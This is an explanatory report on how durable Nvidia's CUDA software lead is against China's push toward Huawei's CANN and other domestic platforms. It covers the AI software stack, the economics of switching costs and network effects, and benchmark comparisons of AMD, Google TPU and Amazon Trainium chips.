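# How durable is Nvidia's CUDA software lead against China's state-backed effort to replace it?

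## What is CUDA, and what software does an AI chip need?

CUDA is the platform that the American chip designer Nvidia provides for programming its graphics processing units (GPUs). It consists of an extension of the C++ language, a compiler, a runtime, a driver and a large collection of libraries, and it works only on Nvidia hardware. GPUs began as chips for drawing video game graphics, but they now do much of the world's AI computing because a neural network is largely a long series of matrix multiplications, and a GPU can perform thousands of the small multiplications in each one at the same time. Chips built for this parallel arithmetic are called accelerators. Other accelerators include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei.

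*Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, estimates that Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity. China wants its companies to switch to domestic chips, and much of the debate over whether they can is about CUDA. Nvidia's software lead is the advantage it would keep even if a Chinese chip were exactly as good as its own. Buyers might still prefer Nvidia because the programs, tools and experienced staff are already available.

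### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Most people who build AI models write in Python and use a framework, a library that supplies the building blocks of neural networks. The usual one is PyTorch, which Meta's AI laboratory released in 2017. Suppose a researcher writes `C = A @ B`, which in PyTorch means "multiply matrix A by matrix B". Each entry of the result is a sum of products:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj

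If both matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, multiplying them takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions in total. The line doesn't refer to any particular chip.

PyTorch treats a matrix multiplication as an operator, meaning one mathematical step of a model. Its dispatcher checks where the two matrices are stored and in what number format, then selects the matching implementation. For matrices in an Nvidia GPU's memory, that is normally a call to cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library. Convolutions and some other neural-network steps go to another Nvidia library, cuDNN.

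cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication. A kernel is a program that carries out an operator on a particular chip, and the library picks one to suit the shape of the matrices, the number format and the GPU model. In CUDA's programming style, which Nvidia calls "single instruction, multiple threads" (SIMT), a programmer writes code for a single thread, such as the one that computes one entry of C, and the chip runs thousands of such threads at once. A beginner can write a correct matrix multiplication this way in a dozen lines, but it will be slow because every thread fetches its own row and column from the GPU's main memory, leaving the arithmetic units waiting most of the time. An expert's kernel cuts the matrices into tiles small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, reuses each tile many times before discarding it, and sends the multiplications to special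 matrix circuits called tensor cores. On a GPU with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, the example would take 0.14 milliseconds at full speed, and how close a kernel gets to that depends largely on optimizations like these.

To launch the kernel, the CUDA runtime puts it in a queue, keeps track of memory and returns control to Python immediately, so the program can line up the next operator while the GPU works on this one. The driver, the software between the operating system and the chip, then loads the machine code and issues the launch command. If the kernel is older than the GPU, the driver can often translate an intermediate form of the code into the new chip's instructions. This is partly why old CUDA programs keep running. In an interview for Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*, Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice-president who led the creation of CUDA, said that code for its first version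 can run on the company's latest architecture, Vera Rubin. Finally, the GPU's scheduling circuits spread the threads over its cores, and the cores write the matrix C to GPU memory.

Framework, libraries, compiler, runtime and driver together form the software stack. The researcher who typed the line sees only the top of it.

Engineers also tune several operators together by fusing them into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results out to memory and reading them back. Buck said that a team of 400 Nvidia software engineers spent four months on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and made it run four times faster on the same GPUs through 38 major optimisations, including kernel fusions. That comes to more than 130 engineer-years for one model on one system, although Buck added that 95% of what the team worked out applies to other models as well. The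 fourfold gain is Nvidia's own figure, and some of it came from a four-bit number format, which makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Even so, the example shows how much better software can raise a chip's speed on a real job (its delivered performance) within a few months.

### Many chips and many users

Large models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, it would take nine H800s, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, just to store them. The chips therefore have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which they do through a communication library. Nvidia's is called NCCL. In a typical operation, the all-reduce, each chip works out corrections to the model from its own share of the training data, and the library adds up the corrections and gives every chip the total. If the library does this slowly, thousands of expensive processors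 sit idle.

DeepSeek's own service shows how much depends on the traffic between chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it for comparison with a Huawei system. DeepSeek uses groups of 32 H800 GPUs to read users' prompts and groups of 144 to write the answers. Part of the model consists of "experts", sub-networks of which it uses only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). In the larger groups each GPU holds just three experts, so almost every token has to travel to other GPUs and back. DeepSeek hides the delay by alternating between two small batches, computing on one while the other's data is on the network.

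A running service also needs a serving engine, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. It groups many users' requests into batches, stores the intermediate results that the model will reuse for the next token, and balances each user's speed against the machine's total output. On Huawei's chips, Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second per chip when users waited up to 50 milliseconds for each token, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. An output figure is therefore of little use without the waiting time.

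An AI chip also needs tools for diagnosing problems. A profiler records which kernels ran, for how long, and where the chip was waiting for data. A debugger lets an engineer stop a kernel and inspect its threads. Without these tools, the tuning described above would be mostly guesswork.

### How CUDA came to hold this place

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it in 2007 as a tool for scientific computing. At the time, scientists ran their programs on ordinary processors and, if they thought of GPUs at all, saw them as parts for gaming computers. Buck says CUDA caught on because it was not a new language. The aim was to take C and "change it as little as possible" while letting the demanding part of a program run on thousands of cores.

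Developers still would not write for hardware nobody had, and customers would not buy hardware without programs. According to McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, Nvidia got around this by using its gaming cards, which were already in many computers. It put CUDA on them, gave the software away (without opening the source code), started a developer conference and sent its people to help scientists move their algorithms to the GPU. One early field was molecular biology, where Klaus Schulten's group at the University of Illinois helped bring simulation tools to the GPU. Buck said that CUDA cost billions and made no money for ten years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a March 2026 keynote that putting it on every gaming card had consumed most of the company's profits (Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026)).

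The return came from deep learning, which few had planned for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two Nvidia GPUs, and it won that year's ImageNet competition. Deep learning researchers then took up GPUs in large numbers, and Nvidia responded with cuDNN, a library of fast neural-network kernels, so that they didn't have to write their own. PyTorch's developers optimised it for Nvidia GPUs from the outset, and according to McMahon they still test and tune new operators on CUDA first. The standard installation also sets PyTorch up for Nvidia GPUs automatically. Most AI developers today write PyTorch and hardly ever touch CUDA itself, so CUDA's hold on them is indirect and comes from things working on Nvidia GPUs without their having to think about it.

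Huang describes the result as a flywheel, in which a large installed base attracts developers, their programs open new markets, and those markets enlarge the installed base. He puts that base at hundreds of millions of GPUs and systems today. Huang has a commercial interest in this account, but Bruegel describes much the same mechanism, which it calls network effects, and notes that Nvidia's free software serves to sell its chips.

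The available figures for the size of the CUDA ecosystem, meaning the libraries, tools and users around the platform, come from Nvidia itself. *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) reports the latest, which are more than 11 million developers and over 1,000 libraries. The developer count calls for some caution, because Nvidia has also given lower ones. *Business*, a chapter of its annual report filed in February 2026, counts over 7.5 million developers "using CUDA and our other software tools", and *20 Years of CUDA*, a notice for its March conference, gives 6 million. CUDA can hardly have gained five million developers in eight months, so the company is probably counting different things. None of the three figures shows how many developers write kernels and how many, presumably far more, run PyTorch on an Nvidia card.

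### Huawei's counterpart

Huawei's accelerators are the Ascend series, and its counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which has been in development since at least 2019. Several other Chinese companies, among them Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Enflame, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head, also design AI accelerators and have their own software. CANN is organized like Nvidia's stack. Zuo and colleagues, most of them Huawei engineers, call its three layers of driver, runtime and libraries analogous to CUDA, and the parts listed on Huawei's developer site correspond fairly closely to Nvidia's.

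| Part | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Platform as a whole | CUDA | CANN |
| Language for writing kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Compiler | nvcc | BiSheng |
| Ready-made kernels | cuDNN, cuBLAS | CANN operator library |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Debugging and profiling | Nsight tools | MindStudio |

PyTorch runs on Ascend chips through an adapter, torch_npu, and Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore. CUDA is free but closed-source, while Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN.

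The internal design of the Ascend chip is quite different from a GPU's, so matching names do not mean that a CUDA kernel will run on it, or that Huawei's version is as good. Opinions on the quality of Huawei's software have differed widely. Zuo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CANN made moving existing work to Ascend "almost friction-free". A few months earlier, an intern at a Chinese company, quoted by McMahon, had called working with the Ascend 910B "a road full of pitfalls", with bugs that had no solutions online and that in some cases only Huawei's own engineers could fix. Both accounts may be honest, since Zuo's team included Huawei engineers with easy access to the people who wrote CANN, which the intern lacked.

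### How to tell whether the lead is eroding

A workable way to measure the software lead is to say it has eroded for a given user when a new model runs on the rival chip as soon and as correctly as on Nvidia's, comes as close to the hardware's top speed, and takes as little labour to get running.

Time is the easiest of these to observe. It is the number of days between a model's release and the day it runs properly on the chip. When that number is zero, the industry calls it day-0 support. But a chip maker can prepare for a famous release by working with the model's developer, as Huawei does with DeepSeek. Day-0 support for a DeepSeek model is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to get a less well-known model, or a researcher's unpublished one, running on the chip.

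Correctness is harder to check. Two kernels for the same operator seldom agree to the last digit, because they add numbers in a different order and round differently. This is usually harmless, but a faulty kernel may make a model's answers slightly worse while leaving them fluent, with no error message. The normal test is to compare scores on standard benchmarks. The Ascend 910 does not support the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek runs its models, so Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit integers. They found its accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. Training is a more severe test, because errors can build up over weeks.

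Comparing delivered performance requires adjusting for differences between the chips. Zuo and colleagues do this by dividing the tokens produced per second by the chip's peak speed on paper. They measured 1,943 tokens per second on a chip with a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second, or 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion, and they report that this exceeds published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The ratio removes much of the advantage of a bigger chip, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the software. The speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on its arithmetic, so a chip with fast memory can score well even with mediocre kernels. Huawei's engineers also tuned their own system and compared it with results that others had published, rather than running the two side by side.

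The last measure is labour, meaning the engineer-months it takes to get a model running well on the rival chip and the yearly effort of keeping it running well as models and frameworks change. Outsiders see the least of it, but it may be the most important measure, because enough labour can achieve the other three. The chipmaker sometimes supplies the labour. According to Financial Times reports cited by McMahon, Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to rewrite their CUDA training code for CANN, much as Nvidia had once done for scientists. A few very large AI developers can expect that kind of help and also have their own kernel engineers. The many smaller users mostly rely on ready-made software. Users outside China have little reason to put in the labour at all, because they can use Nvidia's stack.

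## What does it cost to leave CUDA, and who can afford it?

A company that moves its AI work off CUDA pays once for the move and then every year for upkeep, because its new platform has fewer users to share that work. Its switching cost is the sum of the two, and it depends a good deal on what other companies do.

### Why each choice depends on the others

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a literature survey, separates two reasons why buyers stay with a supplier. The first is switching costs, which arise when a buyer wants its next purchase to work with what it already has. A laboratory that has written a hundred CUDA kernels would be tied to CUDA even if nobody else used it. The second is network effects, which arise when a buyer wants to be compatible with other users, for instance so that it can run the same programs. A laboratory that downloads all its kernels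 depends on other people continuing to write them.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) begins with the telephone, which becomes more useful as more people get one. The effect can also be indirect. People choosing a personal computer care how many others have bought the same kind, because popular machines get more software. Foreign cars at first sold slowly in part because buyers knew that fewer mechanics had experience with them. Similarly, a researcher gains nothing directly when a stranger buys an Nvidia GPU, but benefits if the stranger writes a library for it or posts the fix for an obscure error.

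Katz and Shapiro's model gives this a price. A buyer values a product at r + v(y), where r is its basic worth to that buyer, y is the number of users the buyer expects it to have, and v(y) is the extra value those users bring. Two equally good but incompatible products can both find buyers only if

price₁ − v(y₁) = price₂ − v(y₂)

so the product with the smaller network has to be cheaper by v(y₁) − v(y₂). For accelerators, that discount is the software lead expressed in money. Because y is an expectation, the same products and the same costs can lead to different outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. The model also assumes that each extra user adds less value than the one before. If that holds for accelerators, a rival doesn't need Nvidia's millions of developers, only enough of them to write and maintain the main libraries.

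Getting even that many is hard, because a developer with a month to spare will write kernels for the chip that people own. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) attributes CUDA's dominance in llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, more to Nvidia's share of the hardware than to sustained engineering work on that part of the program. A chip maker without users gets no such help from developers. Developers might all be better off moving together, but whoever goes first bears the largest burden. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads get around this by contributing thin layers that swap CUDA's function calls for their own. This fits another of Katz and Shapiro's results, that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility and firms with large ones tend to oppose it.

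Some economists doubt that network effects trap a market so firmly. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many of them. A chip maker owns its platform, so it can fund the early software itself and recover the money later, as Nvidia did with CUDA, which was unprofitable for ten years. Contracts that resolve network effects are easiest to reach between a few large parties. Scientists who use machine learning to simulate atoms are a small field, and *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that they have limited leverage over large vendors and that research groups with few resources struggle to move to new hardware. It recommends that the groups agree on a short list of operations and negotiate together, in effect as one large customer.

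### What a move involves

The first cost of leaving CUDA is rewriting kernels. Most PyTorch code needs little change, and Bruegel thinks torch_npu, Huawei's PyTorch adapter, has lowered the biggest single switching cost. Companies still have to rewrite their custom kernels, especially fused ones, that no library supplies.

The next step is to check that the numbers are still right. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that when large models were served on Huawei's Ascend chips, many of the hardest bugs silently corrupted results instead of causing crashes. Only a layer-by-layer comparison with a trusted version caught them. A company leaving CUDA may therefore need to keep some Nvidia chips to check its work.

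Small errors in porting code can matter. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) tested ports of LoRA+, a method for adapting a trained model to a new task. In its original paper, LoRA+ beat an older method by 82.0% to 81.3% on a language test. The original code scored 81.39% when rerun on an Nvidia GPU, so a port that lost a tenth of a point would have reversed the finding. Accuracy on Google's TPUs stayed close to the GPU's, but in one version, old libraries silently ran the model on the computer's ordinary processor instead of the TPU when CUDA was missing.

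Staff also have to learn a new kernel language, debugger and profiler, and work more slowly while they learn. They lose the help of other CUDA users as well, which is harder to price. An engineer with a CUDA problem is much more likely to find a solution online than McMahon's intern was with the Ascend 910B.

A company that leaves CUDA has to keep paying for maintenance, much of which other people do for CUDA users. New models bring new operators, and new versions of PyTorch or a serving engine can break working code. The Ascend study calls this a "portability tax". It recommends keeping all chip-specific settings in one place, testing every change automatically on the target chips, and sending fixes back to the vendor so that the company's private version doesn't drift away from the public one.

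### When leaving pays

These costs can be set against what the company would save on chips. It should leave if

A × T × (1 − p) > F + U × T

where

- A is the company's yearly spending on Nvidia chips;
- T is the number of years it expects to use the rival chips;
- F is the one-off cost of the port, including the checking and retraining;
- U is the yearly upkeep;
- p is the cost of a given amount of work on the rival chip as a share of its cost on Nvidia's. It equals the price ratio (the rival's price divided by Nvidia's) divided by the ratio of delivered performance.

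In an invented example, the rival chip costs 0.6 times as much as Nvidia's and delivers 0.75 times the performance, so p = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8, a saving of 20%. The port costs $1.8 million, upkeep is $0.9 million a year, and the company plans for three years. Its switching cost is $1.8 million + 3 × $0.9 million = $4.5 million, and it breaks even if it spends $7.5 million a year on chips. A lab spending $5 million a year would save $3 million over the three years and lose $1.5 million overall, so it stays with Nvidia. A lab spending $1 billion a year would save $600 million, and would still come out ahead if the move cost a hundred times as much.

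The software lead is therefore weakest with a few huge buyers and strongest with the many small ones. For the huge buyers, F and U hardly matter compared with p, the rival's delivered performance. If p in the example fell from 0.75 to 0.65, the break-even would rise from $7.5 million to $19.5 million a year. At 0.6, switching would save nothing, so no buyer of any size would leave.

Big buyers can also pay engineers to lower p. Nvidia's work on DeepSeek-R1 took over 130 engineer-years, or about $40 million if an engineer costs $300,000 a year (another invented figure). A lab spending $1 billion a year would earn that back in one year if similar work on the rival chip lowered p by four percentage points. The same reduction would save a lab spending $5 million a year only $200,000.

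The rule leaves out electricity and delay. The price ratio should include electricity, because estimates cited by Bruegel suggest that Huawei's chips use two to four times as much energy for the same output. Delay can cost more than engineering, since three idle months would waste $250 million of a $1 billion yearly budget. The rule also applies to each job separately, so a company that spends $1 billion on 200 unrelated projects of $5 million each is more like 200 small labs than one big one, except where the projects can share a port.

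Nvidia can also cut its prices. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so its products cost it about a quarter of what it charges. If it cut its price by a quarter in the example, the rival's price ratio would rise to 0.8 and p to about 1.07, which would wipe out the saving. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that a seller with one price for everyone has to give the same discount to customers who would never have left. It may prefer to lose some buyers, unless it can bargain with the big ones individually.

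### How concentrated the buyers are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google already relies mainly on its own chips, as the rule predicts for a buyer of its size. It holds about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* around three quarters of that comes from its TPUs. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia.

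Nvidia's sales are also concentrated. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the six months to July (Nvidia, 2026), but these may not be the companies that use the chips, because direct customers include distributors and firms that assemble servers for others. A better guide is Nvidia's split of data centre revenue between "hyperscale" customers, meaning the big public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and everyone else. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion total, or 56%, in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their share was 69% a year earlier, according to Nvidia's quarterly table, and sales to everyone else nearly tripled over the year. Many of those other customers are also large, since they include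 specialised AI clouds and government projects.

Many AI chips are used by companies that don't own them, which weakens the case that a few decisions could move most of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which puts OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending at about $50 billion. A tenant of that size can pay to port its code many times over. But Epoch AI also concludes that most AI computing probably goes to users other than the top laboratories. A cloud company picks the chips, but each tenant would have to port its own code, so a cloud company with thousands of small tenants has good reason to buy chips that their programs already run on. Companies have much more freedom to choose chips for their own products, such as the systems Google and Meta use to rank advertisements.

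Epoch AI's ownership data treat all Chinese companies as one group, so they don't show how concentrated buying is within China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is certainly large enough to leave CUDA. It bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, according to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. It planned to spend about $14 billion on them in 2026 if it could get Nvidia's H200, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in de Sa-Mota's *ByteDance plans to spend $14B on Nvidia AI chips in 2026* (2026). That is nearly 2,000 times the break-even in the example.

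Ordinary Chinese companies are also moving to domestic chips, though more gradually. A survey of 60 executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, described by Fortune (2026), found that they expected domestic chips to rise from 30% to 46% of their accelerator budgets within a year, according to TrendForce. The sample is small, and the results don't show whether companies prefer domestic chips or cannot get Nvidia's.

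### What a state can change

A government can change every term of the rule. The most direct way is to withhold Nvidia's chips. About ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the H200, but none had received any because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. American export controls also restrict the supply.

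A company that cannot buy Nvidia chips still has to pay for the port (F) and its upkeep (U). Being forced to switch, without other help, is hardest on the smallest users. In the example, the lab that spent $5 million a year would now pay $5.5 million for the same work, only 10% more: $4 million for chips, $0.9 million for upkeep and $0.6 million for a year's share of the port. A lab that spent $500,000 would pay $1.9 million, nearly four times as much, and would probably rent from a cloud company or give up the project.

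The state can also pay F once for everyone. In the example, a thousand companies that each ported the same operators would spend $1.8 billion in total, while one public project could port them for $1.8 million and give the code away. This works for shared parts such as libraries and framework adapters, but each company still has to convert kernels that only it uses. Third, the state can subsidise p by paying part of the price of domestic chips. With the same invented numbers, the break-even falls as follows.

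| Terms | Yearly chip spending at which leaving pays |
|---|---|
| No help | $7.5 million |
| State pays F | $4.5 million |
| State pays a quarter of the rival chip's price | $3.75 million |
| Both | $2.25 million |

The $5 million lab would leave CUDA under any of the three kinds of help. The subsidy costs the state more because the bill grows with every chip sold. It would cost $1 million a year for this lab alone, while a port that everyone can use would cost $1.8 million once. Spending on F does not reduce the yearly upkeep, which soon becomes the larger part of the switching cost for small users.

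A government can also change what companies expect each other to do. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer's choice depends on how many users it expects a platform to have. If there is a credible commitment that large Chinese companies will move to Ascend, it makes more sense for developers to write libraries for it and for smaller companies to rely on those libraries. If companies expect the policy to lapse, or Nvidia's chips to return, they have a reason to wait.

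## How much of Nvidia's hold comes from software rather than from chips and supply?

Outside China, companies that need accelerators can buy them from Nvidia or its American rival AMD, or rent the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Their choices give some idea of how much CUDA matters when no government is pushing buyers toward an alternative. The chips also differ in quality, so these choices don't separate the effect of software from that of hardware. The best evidence comes from cases where only the software or only the hardware changes.

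### AMD's similar chips and weaker software

AMD's MI355X comes closest to a fair comparison. It has 288 gigabytes of fast memory against 192 for Nvidia's B200, according to Tom's Hardware, but AMD's software stack, ROCm, is less mature than CUDA. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, tests both companies' chips in an open-source benchmark called InferenceX. According to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), the benchmark runs continuously on hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. A typical test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. SemiAnalysis measures tokens per second per chip and per user, and calculates the cost per token from its own estimates of what the hardware costs to own and run.

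DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in late April 2026. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested it immediately on Nvidia and AMD chips. The serving engines vLLM and SGLang supported the model on Nvidia's chips from release, and most of the published settings for the newer GPUs worked without major trouble. On AMD's MI355X, the model would not run in its original format, a mix of four-bit and eight-bit numbers. An eight-bit version ran, but each user got only one or two tokens per second, far slower than people read.

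AMD's engineers raised the MI355X's output more than a hundredfold within 26 days, almost entirely by replacing PyTorch's generic fallback routines with kernels written for the chip. The chip and the model had not changed, so missing software caused nearly all of the first-day shortfall. Some software was still missing in June, when AMD's chips could not serve V4 Pro with the work split across several servers. Nvidia's chips had done this on the first day.

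Nvidia's own serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, also failed. One of its kernels was written for internal vectors 4,096 numbers long, as in the smaller V4 Flash, but V4 Pro's are 7,168. A check in the code caught the mismatch and stopped the program. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and the engine then produced corrupted text for more than a week without crashing, until SemiAnalysis's engineers wrote a fix. The early advantage therefore came less from Nvidia's own program than from the vLLM and SGLang developers, who make new models work on Nvidia's chips first, a network effect of the kind Katz and Shapiro described.

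Nvidia's chips also got faster after release. The B200's output on V4 Pro rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in six weeks with no change in hardware, so AMD has to catch up with software that is also improving.

### How far the gap had moved by August

Coding agents put different demands on a chip because they work through a task in many steps and send the whole conversation back to the model at each one. Their prompts become very long while the answers stay short. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tests this workload by replaying 393 coding sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis, in which the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. A chip can serve such requests cheaply only if it keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, and reuses them at the next step. The test therefore covers request routing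 and the movement of data between memories as well as the kernels.

AMD and Nvidia were now close on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Until 21 August, AMD's MI355X running SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar. The B200 then moved ahead after engineers at Nvidia and at Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's maintainers, improved vLLM. The B200 running SGLang and the newer B300 were already ahead of the MI355X. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the MI355X fell behind mainly when serving many users at once, despite having 1.5 times the B200's memory, because AMD had not yet tuned the kernels for that case.

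The gap was much wider on other models. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's chips were more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user when both companies' chips ran SGLang. On GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, Nvidia's cost per token was up to five times lower at 150 tokens per second per user. Quilici and colleagues calculate that Nvidia would be cheaper at this speed even if the rival chip were free, because the owner would still have to pay to power and house it. No discount could then bring p below 1 in the rule for when leaving pays.

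On GLM 5.3, AMD's MI355X running the company's own serving engine, ATOM, beat Nvidia's most powerful system in the test, the GB300 NVL72, on performance per dollar over part of the range. This is the most direct evidence of AMD's software problem, because the chip is the same and only the engine differs. The comparison is rough, though, because the ATOM result uses an experimental measure that combines waiting time with generation speed, while the fivefold gap was measured at a single speed. Few customers can benefit from ATOM because it lacks many features, and according to Quilici and colleagues only a small advertising unit at Alibaba uses it in production.

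AMD also has trouble making separate improvements work together. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, report that DeepSeek-R1, split across AMD servers, scored about 80% on a test of school mathematics when it handled 64 requests at once, and about 94% at all other loads. They blame much of AMD's slow progress on a shortage of test machines, since AMD's engineers have less than a tenth as much stable computing capacity as Nvidia's. AMD is getting faster, though. It took months to match Nvidia at split serving for DeepSeek-R1, but had split serving working for MiniMax M3 on the day of release.

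These results probably overstate how well both Nvidia's and AMD's chips perform in general, because the companies' engineers tune for the models in the benchmark. AgentX alone prompted more than 70 changes to open-source serving software. A company with an unusual model can't count on the same tuning, and the lack of it would probably reduce performance more on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's.

### Developers who work largely without CUDA

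Companies can build leading AI models without CUDA. Google runs every generation of its Gemini models on its TPUs. Google executives Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) say in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* that Anthropic also trains and serves its Claude models on them. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, and The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* puts the company's planned use in 2027 at 3.5 gigawatts.

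*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published in September, reported the first independent test of how TPUs compare on cost, running Qwen3.5 on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. Ironwood was slower than Nvidia's chips over most of the range, and its advantage came from its lower cost. At 20 tokens per second per user, it gave 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the price an outside customer pays, and 77% more at Google's own cost. Users waited longer for the first token on Ironwood, 5.4 seconds against 3.8.

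The test favoured Ironwood in two ways. All the chips used eight-bit numbers, because Ironwood cannot calculate directly in the four-bit formats that Nvidia's newer chips support. Nvidia still leads when it uses those formats. The test also left out split serving. With it, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 was about 30% ahead per dollar in the middle of the range, even with Ironwood priced at Google's own cost. Google has used split serving internally for years, but outside customers did not yet have an optimised version.

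Getting that one model to run well took hundreds of engineering hours, and others would take more because Ironwood multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 by 256, and the compiler pads smaller ones with zeros. Meta's Llama 3 8B divides its attention step into pieces 128 numbers wide, so that step can use at most half of the matrix unit. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses pieces 64 wide, which limits it to a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs work on much smaller tiles and lose almost nothing on either model. Google can design Gemini to fit its chips, but a customer who downloads a model has to use it as it is.

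Google's earlier attempts to run PyTorch on TPUs used layers that translated it for other software, which caused many problems. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced a replacement that lets PyTorch use a TPU as an ordinary device. It was still in private testing in early September, and Google planned to open it in October. Google had managed without it because its researchers could use JAX, the company's own framework.

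Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to judge because SemiAnalysis's August test did not include them. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that Trainium2 lagged Nvidia's systems in many ways but offered a lot of memory bandwidth for its cost, which suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning. Anthropic helped design the chip, and by December 2025 it was running its own serving engine and kernels on Trainium, according to SemiAnalysis. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now advertises that PyTorch users can switch with one line of code. That may be enough to get a program running, but Anthropic's use of its own kernels suggests that making it run fast takes much more work.

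Unlike most companies, these developers have compiler and kernel engineers, a few models that use most of their computing, and budgets large enough that a port costs relatively little. Google also never had to move Gemini off CUDA, so its success shows that a developer can do without CUDA but not how much leaving it costs. Anthropic is better evidence of that cost, since it sells no chips and works on several platforms. It has also announced 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips.

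### Memory, links and supply

Software and hardware can each slow a chip down, and the culprit changes with the job. To produce the next token for its users, a system does arithmetic, reads from memory and exchanges data between chips. If the three overlap perfectly, the time for one step is still at least

max(arithmetic ÷ computing speed, data read ÷ memory speed, data exchanged ÷ link speed)

Suppose, as an invented example, that each step takes a chip at least 4 milliseconds to compute, 10 to read memory and 6 to send data to other chips, with all three overlapping, and that poor kernels stretch the step to 40. Better kernels can cut it to 10, after which only faster memory can shorten it on the same number of chips. If engineers then spread the model over more chips, each chip has less to read but more to send, and the links between chips may become the limit.

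The links between chips matter for large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts, so eight GPUs hold 32 each, while 64 GPUs hold four each. Using 64 GPUs leaves more memory on each for users' data, but the chips must exchange much more data, as they do in DeepSeek's own service. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack with its fast NVLink connections. The B200, B300 and MI355X have such links only within groups of eight GPUs and use a slower network between groups. In June the GB300 led every other system on DeepSeek V4 Pro with SGLang, and Shan and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to those links. A gap between the MI355X and the B200 is therefore mostly due to software, while a gap between the MI355X and the GB300 also reflects the interconnect.

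On the smaller MiniMax M3, eight-GPU servers performed better per dollar than Nvidia's racks, because the racks cost more and nobody had yet written well-tuned kernels for spreading that model across many GPUs. AMD had a different problem with the same model. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, ROCm had long lacked a function for copying many blocks of memory at once, so keeping old parts of a conversation in the server's ordinary memory was too slow.

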